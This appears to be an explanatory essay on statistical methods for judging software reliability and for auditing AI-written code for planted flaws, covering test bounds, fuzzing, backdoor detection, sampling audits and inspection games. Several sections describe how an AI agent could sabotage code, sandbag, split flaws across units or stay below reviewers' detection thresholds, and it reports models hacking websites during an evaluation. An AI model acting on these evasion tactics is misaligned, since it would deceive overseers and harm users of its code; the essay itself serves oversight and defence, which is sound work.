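After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. A stronger claim has to come from the prior. In one example, an assessor wants to conclude from the same test that the program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without a failure. With the prior used in that example, the assessor must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

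### Replies to the 1993 argument

In the main replies, researchers accept this arithmetic and look for evidence beyond the test. One source of evidence is the developer's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which is far too low for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this optimistic, because the new project may differ from the old ones. An AI agent's record is even harder to use if its developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

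Computers have also become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that simulation had made very large numbers of tests feasible. They said the main doubts then become whether the simulation is faithful and whether the oracle, the part of the test that decides if an answer is right, can be trusted. They also objected to readers who attributed a fixed limit to them, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

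The most promising reply uses evidence, such as a mathematical proof, about whether the program has any faults at all. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 50% chance of being faultless and has no opinion about its failure rate if it does have faults. In the worst case consistent with this belief, a program that has passed n tests has an 83% chance of passing n more, compared with 50% under the ignorance prior. If the initial belief is 90%, the figure is 97%. A single failure invalidates the argument, because it rules out perfection and leaves the assessor with no belief about the program's failure rate. The assessor must also justify the initial 50% or 90%, which is difficult for code that an agent has only recently written.

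Engineers can also design a system so that no single program has to be extremely reliable. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, the software-based safety system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a separate hardwired system had a target of one in 10,000. If the two fail independently, both fail on one demand in ten million. About 4,600 tests without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the software meets its target.

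### When more clean tests stop helping

All these bounds assume that tests are independent, so that each one is a new chance for the program to fail. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when an assessor is unsure of this. In the extreme case of dependence, all the tests in a series have the same outcome. A program with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole series, however many tests it contains.

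Salako and Zhao gave this kind of dependence a 5% chance and calculated the lowest confidence, consistent with the assessor's beliefs, that the probability of failure was at most 1 in 10,000. As clean tests accumulated, this confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. The fall depends on the assumption that no program is perfect. If even a good program should fail occasionally, an extremely long clean run starts to look more like a sign of faulty testing. Preliminary results suggest that doubts about independence reduce confidence much less if the assessor allows some chance that the program is faultless.

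Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary causes of such dependence: tests that are too easy, and an oracle that doesn't recognise wrong answers. Suppose a program is equally likely to be faultless or to fail once in 1,000 requests, and there is a 5% chance that the oracle can't detect its failures. However many tests the program passes, the chance that it is faulty never drops below about 4.8%. After a few thousand tests, checking the oracle is therefore more useful than running more tests.

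### Estimating the chance of something new

The rule of three uses only the number of passes and failures. A test run can also record what the program did each time, such as which path it took through the code. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test reveals a behaviour not seen before. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate it, which grew out of their wartime work on codes:

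discovery probability ≈ f₁/n

Here f₁ is the number of behaviours that appeared in exactly one of the n tests. The estimate works because any test, had it come last, would have revealed a new behaviour if no other test had shown the same one, and that is true of f₁ of the n tests. If 12 behaviours appear once in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 1.2%.

Chao's estimator can't count extremely rare behaviours, but they are much less of a problem here, because even a thousand of them add almost nothing to the chance that the next test reveals something new.

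If behaviour i has probability pᵢ, the estimate averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, while the true value averages Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but it can easily be too low in a particular sample. Skorski (2021) proved in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* that its mean squared error can be as large as about 0.608/n. In that worst case, the typical error with 100 tests is almost eight percentage points.

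### A fuzzing example

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs automatically. Böhme treats testing like a survey of species in a rainforest: each input is an animal, and the behaviour it triggers is its species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-reading library, and a second tool made the library crash whenever it misused memory. The results after 12 and 24 hours were:

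| | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated discovery probability | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Expected inputs until the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

AFL's progress had slowed almost tenfold, but its display made it seem to be speeding up. At 12 hours, the display showed that the last new path had appeared 18 minutes earlier, compared with only 31 seconds earlier at 24 hours.

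Böhme counts a crash as a new behaviour, so the chance that the next input causes the first crash can't exceed the discovery probability. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much tighter limit on that chance, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ after 24 hours. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to reach. It does not cover wrong output on paths already seen, such as a photograph with the wrong colours, because the tools would not detect it.

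AFL's inputs are not independent, however. It keeps inputs that reach new paths and makes further inputs from them, so one lucky discovery can lead it to a whole new region of the program. After ten minutes, AFL had covered 70.5% of the library's statements, and Böhme's method predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most later predictions were within a percentage point. In tests on six programs, which took 8.2 months of computing time, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, despite the bias caused by this dependence.

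The computer scientist John Rushby had objected earlier that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour is continuous, while software may behave completely differently on two similar inputs. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme replies that these estimates don't assume continuity. This is correct, but the estimates concern how often new behaviour will occur, not whether it exists, so a branch that runs on one input in 10³⁰ would have no visible effect on the figures in the table.

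### A bound for users instead of fuzzers

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) applies the same formula to people trying out a program before release. If users encounter defects n times in total, and s defects turn up exactly once, the paper uses s/n as an upper bound on the chance that a user encounters a defect nobody has found yet.

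The derivation assumes that every singleton comes from an endless supply of rare defects that never repeat. Under that model, s/n is the value that makes the data most likely. Some singletons will be common defects that happened to appear only once, so the estimate is too high on average.

They tested it on an artificial program with 20 equally common defects:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true value | Estimate at least as high as the truth |
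|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% of samples |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

The last column shows that s/n is a bound only on average. With 25 encounters, it was too low almost half the time. A 95% bound should be too low no more than 5% of the time. The 89% offers limited reassurance because it is also the share of samples in which all 20 defects had turned up. When one defect was missing, the true value was 5%, but the estimate was usually zero or 1%. A developer should therefore add a margin for sampling error, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest.

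The choice of n also matters. Every draw in the simulation is an encounter with a defect, so s/n estimates the share of future encounters that will involve a new defect. If 10,000 people try a program and report 500 encounters, including 20 singletons, that estimate is 4%. To estimate the share of users who will encounter a new defect, the developer must divide the 20 singletons by all 10,000 people, which gives 0.2%.

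The method needs automatic records of how many users each defect affects. Public bug lists are unsuitable because people rarely report a defect that is already listed, so common defects can appear only once, as rare ones do. The users must also be typical of later customers. The estimate ignores severity, so a misspelt message counts as much as a lost payment.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the bound also covers defects hidden behind others, since a user has to get past the first defect to reach the second. This holds only for the version that was tested. If a known crash stops 30% of users from reaching the checkout page, fixing it lets those users reach code they have never used, and the old s/n does not cover any defects they find there.

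### When AI agents write the tests

The bounds apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose 30 of a shop's 3,000 clean tests were refunds. Those 30 tests can't rule out a refund failure rate of 9.5%. If 20% of customers' requests are refunds, the overall failure rate could be 1.9%, which is 19 times the bound of 1 in 1,000 from the full set of tests. The bound doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker can choose inputs freely.

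AI agents can easily write thousands of tests, but they don't draw them from the operational profile. They write the examples that seem worth testing, and as Wang and colleagues found with dates, they can repeatedly skip the same case. Three thousand such tests may contain only 50 different ideas, which would make 3/3,000 much too low a bound. Repetition also distorts the Good-Turing estimate. If every behaviour in the agent's tests appears at least twice, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, but this only means that the agent is unlikely to think of anything new.

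The agent usually supplies the expected answers as well, so it is also the test oracle, and a misread specification creates the dependence that Salako and Zhao describe. If the agent revised its code until these tests passed, it stopped work because the results were clean, so they can't serve as a random sample of the finished program's behaviour.

An overseer can still use an agent to do most of the work. The agent can build a system that draws requests at random from production records, with personal details removed, and runs them on a frozen version of the code. The expected answers should come from a source other than the agent, such as the program that the new code replaces or a person who checks a sample against the specification. If the agent changes the code after a failure, the team should draw new requests, since the agent may have fitted its repair to the old ones.

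## What deliberate planting does to the estimates

The methods described so far treat defects as accidents, so they assume that a defect's location is unrelated to how people will search for it. An author who plants a flaw can choose its location with that search in mind.

Suppose a program could contain many different flaws, and their capture probabilities (the chance that a given reviewer finds each one) are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An accidental flaw is a random draw, so a reviewer finds it half the time on average. The lowest of n random draws averages 1/(n + 1), so an author who compares 99 possible flaws and plants the one that is hardest to find gets an average capture probability of 1%. Four independent reviewers would all miss a flaw with a 50% capture probability 6% of the time, and one with a 1% capture probability 96% of the time.

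### Which assumption fails in each method

Capture-recapture assumes that missed defects resemble at least some of those that reviewers found. In the earlier example, four reviewers found 30 defects and Chao's estimator gave a total of 38. If the code also contains a planted flaw that each reviewer has a 0.1% chance of finding, there is a 99.6% chance that all four miss it and the estimate stays at 38. Accidental defects can be just as hard to find, but an overseer can learn from older code how common they are. That record doesn't help with an author who picks a flaw because reviewers miss it. AI reviewers can also miss the same deliberate flaws. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 of 1,088 got past all three of its reviewers. If the reviewers had missed flaws independently, at the same individual rates, only one or two would have got through.

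Seeding assumes that the seeds are as hard to find as the target. If a planted flaw is only a thousandth as likely to turn up as each remaining seed, Mills's test with 49 seeds exposes it less than 0.5% of the time, instead of the 98% expected if they were equally likely. Using 10,000 seeds would raise the chance to only about 1%. Mutation testing makes the same assumption about mutants. A test suite may kill 95% of them, but it can't detect a planted flaw that none of its inputs triggers.

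Growth models assume that every defect contributes to the rate of discovery. The team that found 60 defects by week 4 and 84 by week 8 had an estimated 16 left. A planted flaw with a one-in-a-million chance of discovery each week would have added 0.000008 to the expected number of discoveries over those eight weeks. The team's log and forecast would have been the same, and the discovery curve would eventually flatten with the flaw still in the code.

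### A flaw that needs one input in 2⁶⁴

Bounds from testing assume that the test inputs resemble those that the program will receive. Suppose exactly one 64-bit number triggers a planted flaw, and a team runs 10¹² tests with random 64-bit numbers. The chance that the triggering number appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)ⁿ ≈ n / 2⁶⁴ = 10¹² / (1.84 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻⁸

That is about 5 in 100 million. At a million tests a second, the run would take 12 days. To have a 95% chance of hitting the number, the team would need to keep testing at that speed for about 1.75 million years.

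The rule of three still gives a correct answer. After 10¹² clean tests, it puts the failure rate below 3 in 10¹², and the true rate for random inputs is far lower. If the flaw were an accident, the team could ignore it, since a service with a million random requests a day would encounter it about once in 50 billion years. But someone who knows the number can trigger the flaw on the first attempt. If such people send a fraction a of real requests, the failure rate is at least a, and tests that leave those people out provide no information about a.

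This calculation applies to inputs chosen blindly. A tool that uses the program's structure to choose inputs, or a person who reads the code, can do much better. Some flaws also have side effects that people notice without triggering the flaw.

### How the XZ Utils backdoor came to light

XZ Utils is a set of data-compression tools included in many Linux systems. In 2024 someone planted a backdoor in it, a hidden way to gain access that could compromise remote logins over SSH. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the affected versions came out in late February and on 9 March.

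Freund (2024) announced the discovery to a security mailing list on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Over the previous weeks, Freund had noticed that SSH logins on a development version of Debian Linux were using a lot of processor time. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was also reporting errors. Freund looked for the cause and found the backdoor.

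None of the estimates in the previous sections helped Freund find the backdoor. He noticed its symptoms in ordinary use, without having to trigger it. A test that checked only whether each login succeeded would have passed, but comparing processor time between the old and new versions might have revealed a problem. Overseers can therefore improve their chances of detecting sabotage by recording measurements such as processor time as well as whether the output is correct.

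The case doesn't show how likely such a discovery is, because nobody knows how many backdoors have gone unnoticed.

### Checking each change for backdoors

The best recent results on automatic detection come from Lily, a tool presented in *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026). Lily is designed to check individual changes (commits) before they enter a project, and whole releases before a Linux distribution adopts them. It compares a program's new version with the previous one. It fuzzes the new version for ten minutes and records which kinds of requests the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.

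Lily raises an alarm only if an input leads to a combination of requests that meets two conditions. The combination must be unusual for the new version, judged by inputs saved from earlier checks, and the old version must not produce it when given the same input. The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source programs, with 20 runs for each change:

| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that caught a planted backdoor | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
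| Runs with a false alarm on safe code | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Using both conditions greatly reduced false alarms. With only one, they occurred in 10% or 14% of runs on safe commits and 20% or 58% of runs on safe releases, depending on the condition. For each program, Lily's reports flagged about a dozen lines or fewer on average, even though releases differed by thousands to millions of lines.

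If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, a tool with these rates would raise about 22 false alarms for every backdoor it caught. A maintainer could probably tolerate that, since 1,000 safe commits would produce only two false alarms. For comparison, Kokkonis and colleagues cite an earlier method that looks for unusual behaviour by contributors instead of examining the code. It caught 15 of 19 attacks on a different set of projects, with an average false-alarm rate of 10.75%.

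The detection rates are based on only 13 different backdoors, because each release test reused one of them. Three came from real incidents, which did not include XZ, and ten were synthetic. Lily caught all 13 at least once in 20 runs. These backdoors are not a random sample of what a future attacker would write, especially one who knows about Lily. Even if they were, the result would be consistent with a tool that can catch only 79% of such backdoors.

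Lily also depends on the fuzzer reaching the relevant code, so it performed worst on releases where the available fuzzing set-up was old. It can't detect a backdoor that was already present before a project adopted Lily. Kokkonis and colleagues offer no hard guarantee and say they aim to make attacks harder.

### Whether defect rates can reveal intent

When someone finds a flaw, the overseer may want to know whether its author planted it. This is now a practical question for AI-written code. In simulations that Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described in summer 2026, frontier models acting as agents covertly changed code.

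It is often impossible to tell from a flaw alone whether it was deliberate, as with the missing check in the bank's withdrawal function. Suppose an honest agent leaves such a flaw in 1% of its tasks, and a sabotaging agent in 2%. Finding one flaw in one task then doubles the odds of sabotage, for example from 1 to 10,000 to 2 to 10,000. Messages, logs or an agent's written reasoning might provide much stronger evidence, but those are not defect statistics.

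Many tasks together can provide stronger evidence. Suppose the overseer compares a suspect agent with a trusted one. If their true flaw rates are p₂ and p₁, the number of tasks needed from each agent is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 1% and 2%:

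n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Each agent therefore has to complete about 2,300 tasks, in which the overseer would expect about 23 flaws from the trusted agent and 46 from the suspect one. The number of tasks depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Trusted agent | Suspect agent | Tasks per agent | Expected flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 280 | 3 and 14 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
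| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 | 77 and 116 |
| 1% | 1.1% | about 163,000 | 1,630 and 1,790 |

The figure in the top row is rough because the formula is inaccurate when there are so few flaws. If the overseer knew the honest rate precisely from a long record, distinguishing 2% from 1% would take about 980 tasks from the suspect agent and none from the trusted one.

These numbers hold only if reviewers find every flaw. If they find half, the observed rates are 0.5% and 1%, and the comparison needs about 4,700 tasks per agent. It needs many more if planted flaws are harder to find than accidental ones. Suppose both agents introduce accidental flaws in 1% of tasks, and the suspect agent plants flaws in another 1%. If reviewers find half of the accidental flaws but only a tenth of the planted ones, the observed rates are 0.5% and 0.6%, and the overseer needs about 86,000 tasks from each agent.

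### Other reasons for an excess of flaws

Even a clear difference in flaw rates may have an innocent cause. The suspect agent may have received harder tasks, vaguer specifications or worse tools. A developer may have updated one of the models during the comparison. Reviewers who know which agent is suspected may read its code more carefully and so find more flaws.

The overseer can remove many of these differences by assigning tasks to the agents at random, giving both the same tools, and hiding the author's identity from reviewers. Repeated mistakes need separate treatment, because an agent that misunderstands a shared library may make the same error in 20 related tasks. If tasks come in groups of 20 with a correlation of only 0.05 within each group, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 4,500.

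Choosing the trusted agent is the hardest part. If it plants flaws at the same rate as the suspect model, the comparison shows no difference. A less capable model probably makes more unintentional mistakes, even if it seems easier to trust. Suppose the weaker model makes them in 2% of tasks, while the suspect model makes them in 1% and plants flaws in another 1%. Both then have a flaw rate of 2%, and the comparison misses the sabotage because the suspect model makes fewer mistakes. Using human programmers as the baseline has the same problem, because they also make mistakes.

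An overseer could instead compare the suspect agent's performance on tasks where sabotage would serve some purpose with its performance on tasks where it would not. Anthropic considered this kind of evidence for sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance, in its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company was not confident that unusually bad performance in some research areas would reveal sandbagging, because the areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

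A well-designed comparison can show that one agent produces more flaws than another under the same conditions. The overseer still has to rule out a gap in the agent's skills before concluding that it intended the flaws.

### What statistics can still limit

Statistical methods are largely useless against a single, carefully placed flaw. Each method relies on an assumption about where flaws are, and an adversary who knows the method can violate that assumption. An agent that plants one flaw in every 2,300 tasks raises a 1% flaw rate to only 1.04%, and the overseer would need about 840,000 tasks per agent to detect the increase reliably.

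The objection is much weaker against sabotage that is careless or frequent. Even with a recall of 5%, reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 60 planted flaws, if they find each one independently of the others. If they search all the code and find none, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence that it contains fewer than 60 flaws of that difficulty. This conclusion depends on knowing the recall for such flaws and on the independence assumption. If the reviewers tend to miss all 60 for the same reason, their chance of finding any could be as low as 5%.

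Finding one planted flaw can lead to the discovery of others, because people then examine everything else the same author wrote. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic argues that catching even a low percentage of attempts to sabotage its safety research would probably prevent major harm, because the company would then search for similar attempts. It expects its researchers to notice frequent, severe sandbagging, but thinks rare, mild sandbagging could plausibly escape its tests.

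This argument works best when the saboteur has to act often. Slowing down a research programme may take hundreds of small failures, which make a statistical trace more likely, whereas a backdoor may need to work only once. An overseer can therefore use defect statistics to put an upper bound on how much sabotage has occurred, but not to rule out a single planted flaw.

### Numbers in developers' risk reports

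Anthropic's sabotage risk reports give their conclusions in words rather than as measured rates. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of AI actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

The February and April 2026 reports rate each reason for reassurance as a weak, moderate or strong "mitigating factor". For code backdoors, the April update lists three moderate ones: the model probably lacks the inclination, monitoring would probably catch clumsy attempts, and ordinary security tools provide another defence. The sections on backdoors give no rate of planted flaws, no comparison with an honest baseline and no margin of error. One of the few figures in the discussion of sandbagging is an expectation that it would at most quadruple the time needed to correctly implement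 a specific experiment or safeguard on a priority project. This is an expected limit on the delay and does not measure how often sabotage occurs.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It was more confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against frequent, visible harm, but not against a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

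Anthropic's next full report, dated 14 August 2026, raised the risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

The August report also breaks risk down into the probability of misaligned behaviour, the expected harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. thezvi also questions how much Anthropic would notice. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic discovered this only in a later review.

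## Random-sample audits and what a clean result proves

A saboteur can hide a flaw in code that reviewers seldom read or tests never reach, but this doesn't make a random sample drawn afterwards any less likely to include it. Suppose an overseer freezes a codebase, divides it into 1,000 units (functions, files or individual changes) and picks 100 at random to examine closely. Every unit then has a 10% chance of selection, including the one with the flaw.

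The overseer has to draw the sample after the code is fixed, because an author who knows the sample can put the flaw somewhere else. The overseer can first record a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single character, and then roll dice to choose the sample. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, describe a similar procedure for elections, in which officials roll ten-sided dice to choose precincts for a hand recount and publish a video of the rolls. The adversary may know the method and every precinct's chance of selection, but can't predict the rolls. Letting the agent that wrote the code draw the sample removes this protection.

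### The chance of selecting a flawed unit

Let N be the number of units, n the number examined and k the number that contain a planted flaw. The first flawed unit is outside the sample with probability (N − n)/N. If it is, the second is outside with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance of selecting at least one flawed unit is therefore:

1 − (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

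The formula includes how many units are flawed but not which ones. For 1,000 units it gives:

| Flawed units | Chance of selecting at least one when n = 100 | Units needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |

Random sampling is an efficient way to catch frequent sabotage, but it is almost useless against a single flaw. If an agent plants flaws in 1% of its changes, a random sample of about 300 changes has a 95% chance of including at least one flawed change, whether the agent has made 10,000 changes or a million. If the agent has planted only one flaw, the overseer has to examine 95% of the changes to have the same chance of including it.

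A 2026 audit shows how little a small clean sample can rule out. Anthropic discovered that its filters against biological misuse had been off for a large number of contractors' chats, and it had Claude Sonnet 5 scan those chats. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. If they drew the 30 from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, as many as 34 of the 378 could still contain misuse, at 95% confidence. The result gives no information about transcripts that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

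A random sample also gives an estimate of the total number of accidental defects. If examiners check 100 of the 1,000 units, find 12 such defects, and are known to catch 60% of those present, the estimated total is 12 / (0.1 × 0.6) = 200. Another sample of 100 could have produced a different count by chance, so the range is roughly 100 to 350.

### When the examiner misses the flaw

Selecting a flawed unit is only half of the job, because the examiner also has to recognise the flaw. If the examiner's recall for it is r, the chance of finding a single planted flaw is:

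(n / N) × r

If an examiner checks 100 of 1,000 units with a recall of 60%, the chance of finding a single flaw is 6%. For five flaws in different units, the chance of finding at least one is about 27%, compared with 41% at perfect recall, assuming that the examiner finds or misses each flaw independently. An examiner who checked all 1,000 units would still miss a single flaw 40% of the time, so at this recall a clean result can't rule out a single flaw with 95% confidence, whatever the sample size.

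Vets and biologists use the same calculation when they test a shipment of animals for disease. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* presents a version that accounts for both random sampling and an imperfect test, including false positives. In a code audit, an auditor can investigate each flag and dismiss the false ones, so false positives take time to check but don't change the chance of finding a real flaw.

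Random sampling protects breadth (n/N) from a saboteur but not depth (recall), so the two aren't interchangeable, even though the formula multiplies them. An AI reviewer that reads all 1,000 units with 30% recall has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, while an expert who reads 100 random units with 90% recall has a 9% chance. But a saboteur who can test flaws against the AI reviewer beforehand may find one that it never notices, which reduces the 30% to zero. The same saboteur can't change the expert's 10% chance of opening the right unit, and can reduce the 90% recall only by writing a flaw that also fools the expert.

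### Sampling in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces this problem when it checks that a country has not taken plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Its inspectors use attribute sampling, in which each item either matches the operator's declaration or clearly does not. *Compliance Quantified*, a textbook on verification, treats mismatches as so obvious that false alarms do not occur.

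If β is the acceptable chance of missing all k falsified items, the sample size is approximately:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/k))

*Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) notes that this approximate formula can give a sample up to three items larger than necessary. For 1,000 units, five flaws and β = 5%, the formula gives 451 instead of the exact 450.

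Inspectors derive k, the number of items tampered with, from the amount of material a diverter needs. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. Krieger and colleagues consider a pond with 2,500 fuel assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter could empty four assemblies or take one pin from each of 384. Taking less from each assembly makes the theft harder to detect there but requires tampering with more assemblies.

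The inspectors have three instruments. The first takes an experienced inspector about three seconds per assembly but detects a problem only if every pin is missing. The second takes about a minute and detects a problem if at least 30% of the pins are missing. The third takes about seven minutes, including the time to move the assembly, and can detect a single missing pin.

Suppose inspectors check ten assemblies with the fastest instrument, 65 with the next and 25 with the slowest. The diverter does best by taking 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just under the 30% threshold, so the 75 faster checks contribute nothing and the chance of detection is 13%. Raising that chance to 90% against every such strategy takes 172, 543 and 379 checks respectively, or about 53 hours of measurement, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic. An overseer who combines a quick scan, an AI reviewer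 and a human expert should expect a saboteur to stay just below what the faster methods can detect.

Safeguards have a large advantage over code audits because they don't have to catch small thefts. According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA judges a plan by its chance of finding a defective item when there are enough defective items to yield a significant quantity. This keeps k above one in the pond. A backdoor can do all its damage from a single function, so k is 1 and the formula gives n = 0.95N.

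### Sampling by possible harm

An overseer can improve on this if some units could do much more harm than others. Election auditors have a similar problem, because a cheat can change more votes in a large precinct than in a small one. Aslam and colleagues use a 2004 congressional race in Ohio with 640 precincts, the largest about 12 times the size of the smallest. They assume a winning margin of 1% and a cheat willing to switch at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct.

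If the precincts were all the same size, the cheat would have to corrupt 16 of them, and a random sample of 93 would have a 92% chance of including at least one of those. With the real sizes, corrupting the seven largest is enough, and the same sample has only a 67% chance of including one. Raising that chance back to 92% takes a sample of 193 precincts if all are equally likely to be selected, but only about 93 on average if larger precincts are more likely to be selected.

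The method they call NEGEXP selects each precinct independently. Applied to code, if hᵢ is the most harm that a flaw in unit i could do, and H is the total harm that the overseer wants to guard against, the chance of selecting unit i is:

pᵢ = 1 − 0.05^(hᵢ/H)

The chance of missing several flawed units is the product of the chances of missing each one. The exponents add, so if the units' possible harm totals H, the sample has a 5% chance of missing them all, however the saboteur divides that harm among them.

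Suppose 20 of the 1,000 units handle logins or payments and could each do harm H, 180 could do a tenth of that, and 800 a hundredth:

| Units | Possible harm of each | Chance of selection | Expected number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | H | 95% | 19 |
| 180 | H/10 | 26% | 47 |
| 800 | H/100 | 3% | 24 |

The overseer examines about 89 units on average and has a 95% chance of selecting a backdoor in the login code, compared with 10% for an ordinary sample of 100 units. If the review detects 60% of the backdoors in the units it examines, the overseer's chance of finding this one is 57%.

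The weights are harder to justify for code than for elections. A precinct can't contribute more votes than it has, but a minor function may have access to everything the rest of the program can reach. XZ Utils only compresses data, yet its backdoor could compromise remote logins. Before giving a unit a low weight, the overseer should make sure the system restricts what the unit can do, for instance by running it without access to the network or to customers' accounts.

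### Flaws spread over several units

Each flaw discussed so far is visible to someone who reads a single unit, but a careful saboteur can split a flaw across units. The bank's withdrawal function in the opening example lacks a check for negative amounts, which is harmless while the web page blocks minus signs. An agent could leave the check out of the function and, in a separate change, remove the block from the web page. An examiner who sees only one of the two changes may reasonably assume that the other unit checks for negative amounts.

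If an examiner can recognise a flaw only by seeing all m of its parts, each in a different unit, a random sample of n out of N units has a chance of roughly (n/N)^m of including them all. For a sample of 100 out of 1,000 units, that is about 1% for two parts and 0.1% for three. Even a sample of 950 units would include all three parts only 86% of the time. But splitting a flaw can also make it easier to detect. If each of three parts looks suspicious by itself, the 100-unit sample has a 27% chance of including at least one, compared with 10% for a flaw in a single unit.

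One remedy is to sample whole tasks instead of units. The auditor picks a random function that handles customers' requests and reads everything a request passes through, from the web page to the database. Each selection takes longer to audit, but the same person sees both halves of the missing check. The auditor would still miss a flaw whose parts interact only through a stored file or a nightly job, unless they follow those as well.

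### Inspection as a game

An overseer who audits a series of releases also has to decide when to inspect. Game theorists have studied this question since the 1960s. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, worked out how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as seismic signals that might be secret nuclear tests. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey later applications to accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring.

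In the smallest version of Dresher's game, an agent delivers two releases and the overseer can afford to examine one. The agent wants to plant one flaw and can see whether the overseer examined the first release before it finishes the second. Assume that an examination always finds a flaw. The overseer scores 1 for catching the agent, −1 if a flaw gets through and 0 if there is none:

| | Agent leaves the first release clean | Agent plants a flaw in the first release |
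|---|---|---|
| Overseer examines the first release | −1 | 1 |
| Overseer waits | 0 | −1 |

The top-left entry is −1 because the agent can safely plant its flaw in the second release once the examination is over. The entry below it is 0 because the overseer can still examine the second release, so the agent plants nothing.

Suppose the overseer examines the first release with probability p. The average score is −p if the agent leaves that release clean and p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if it does not. The overseer's best choice makes these equal:

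−p = 2p − 1, so p = 1/3

The overseer should therefore examine the first release a third of the time, which gives an average score of −1/3. The general solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the same result. If the agent could not see whether the overseer had examined a release, the overseer could examine either release with equal probability and raise the average score to 0. The overseer therefore benefits from hiding from the agent which of its releases people have examined.

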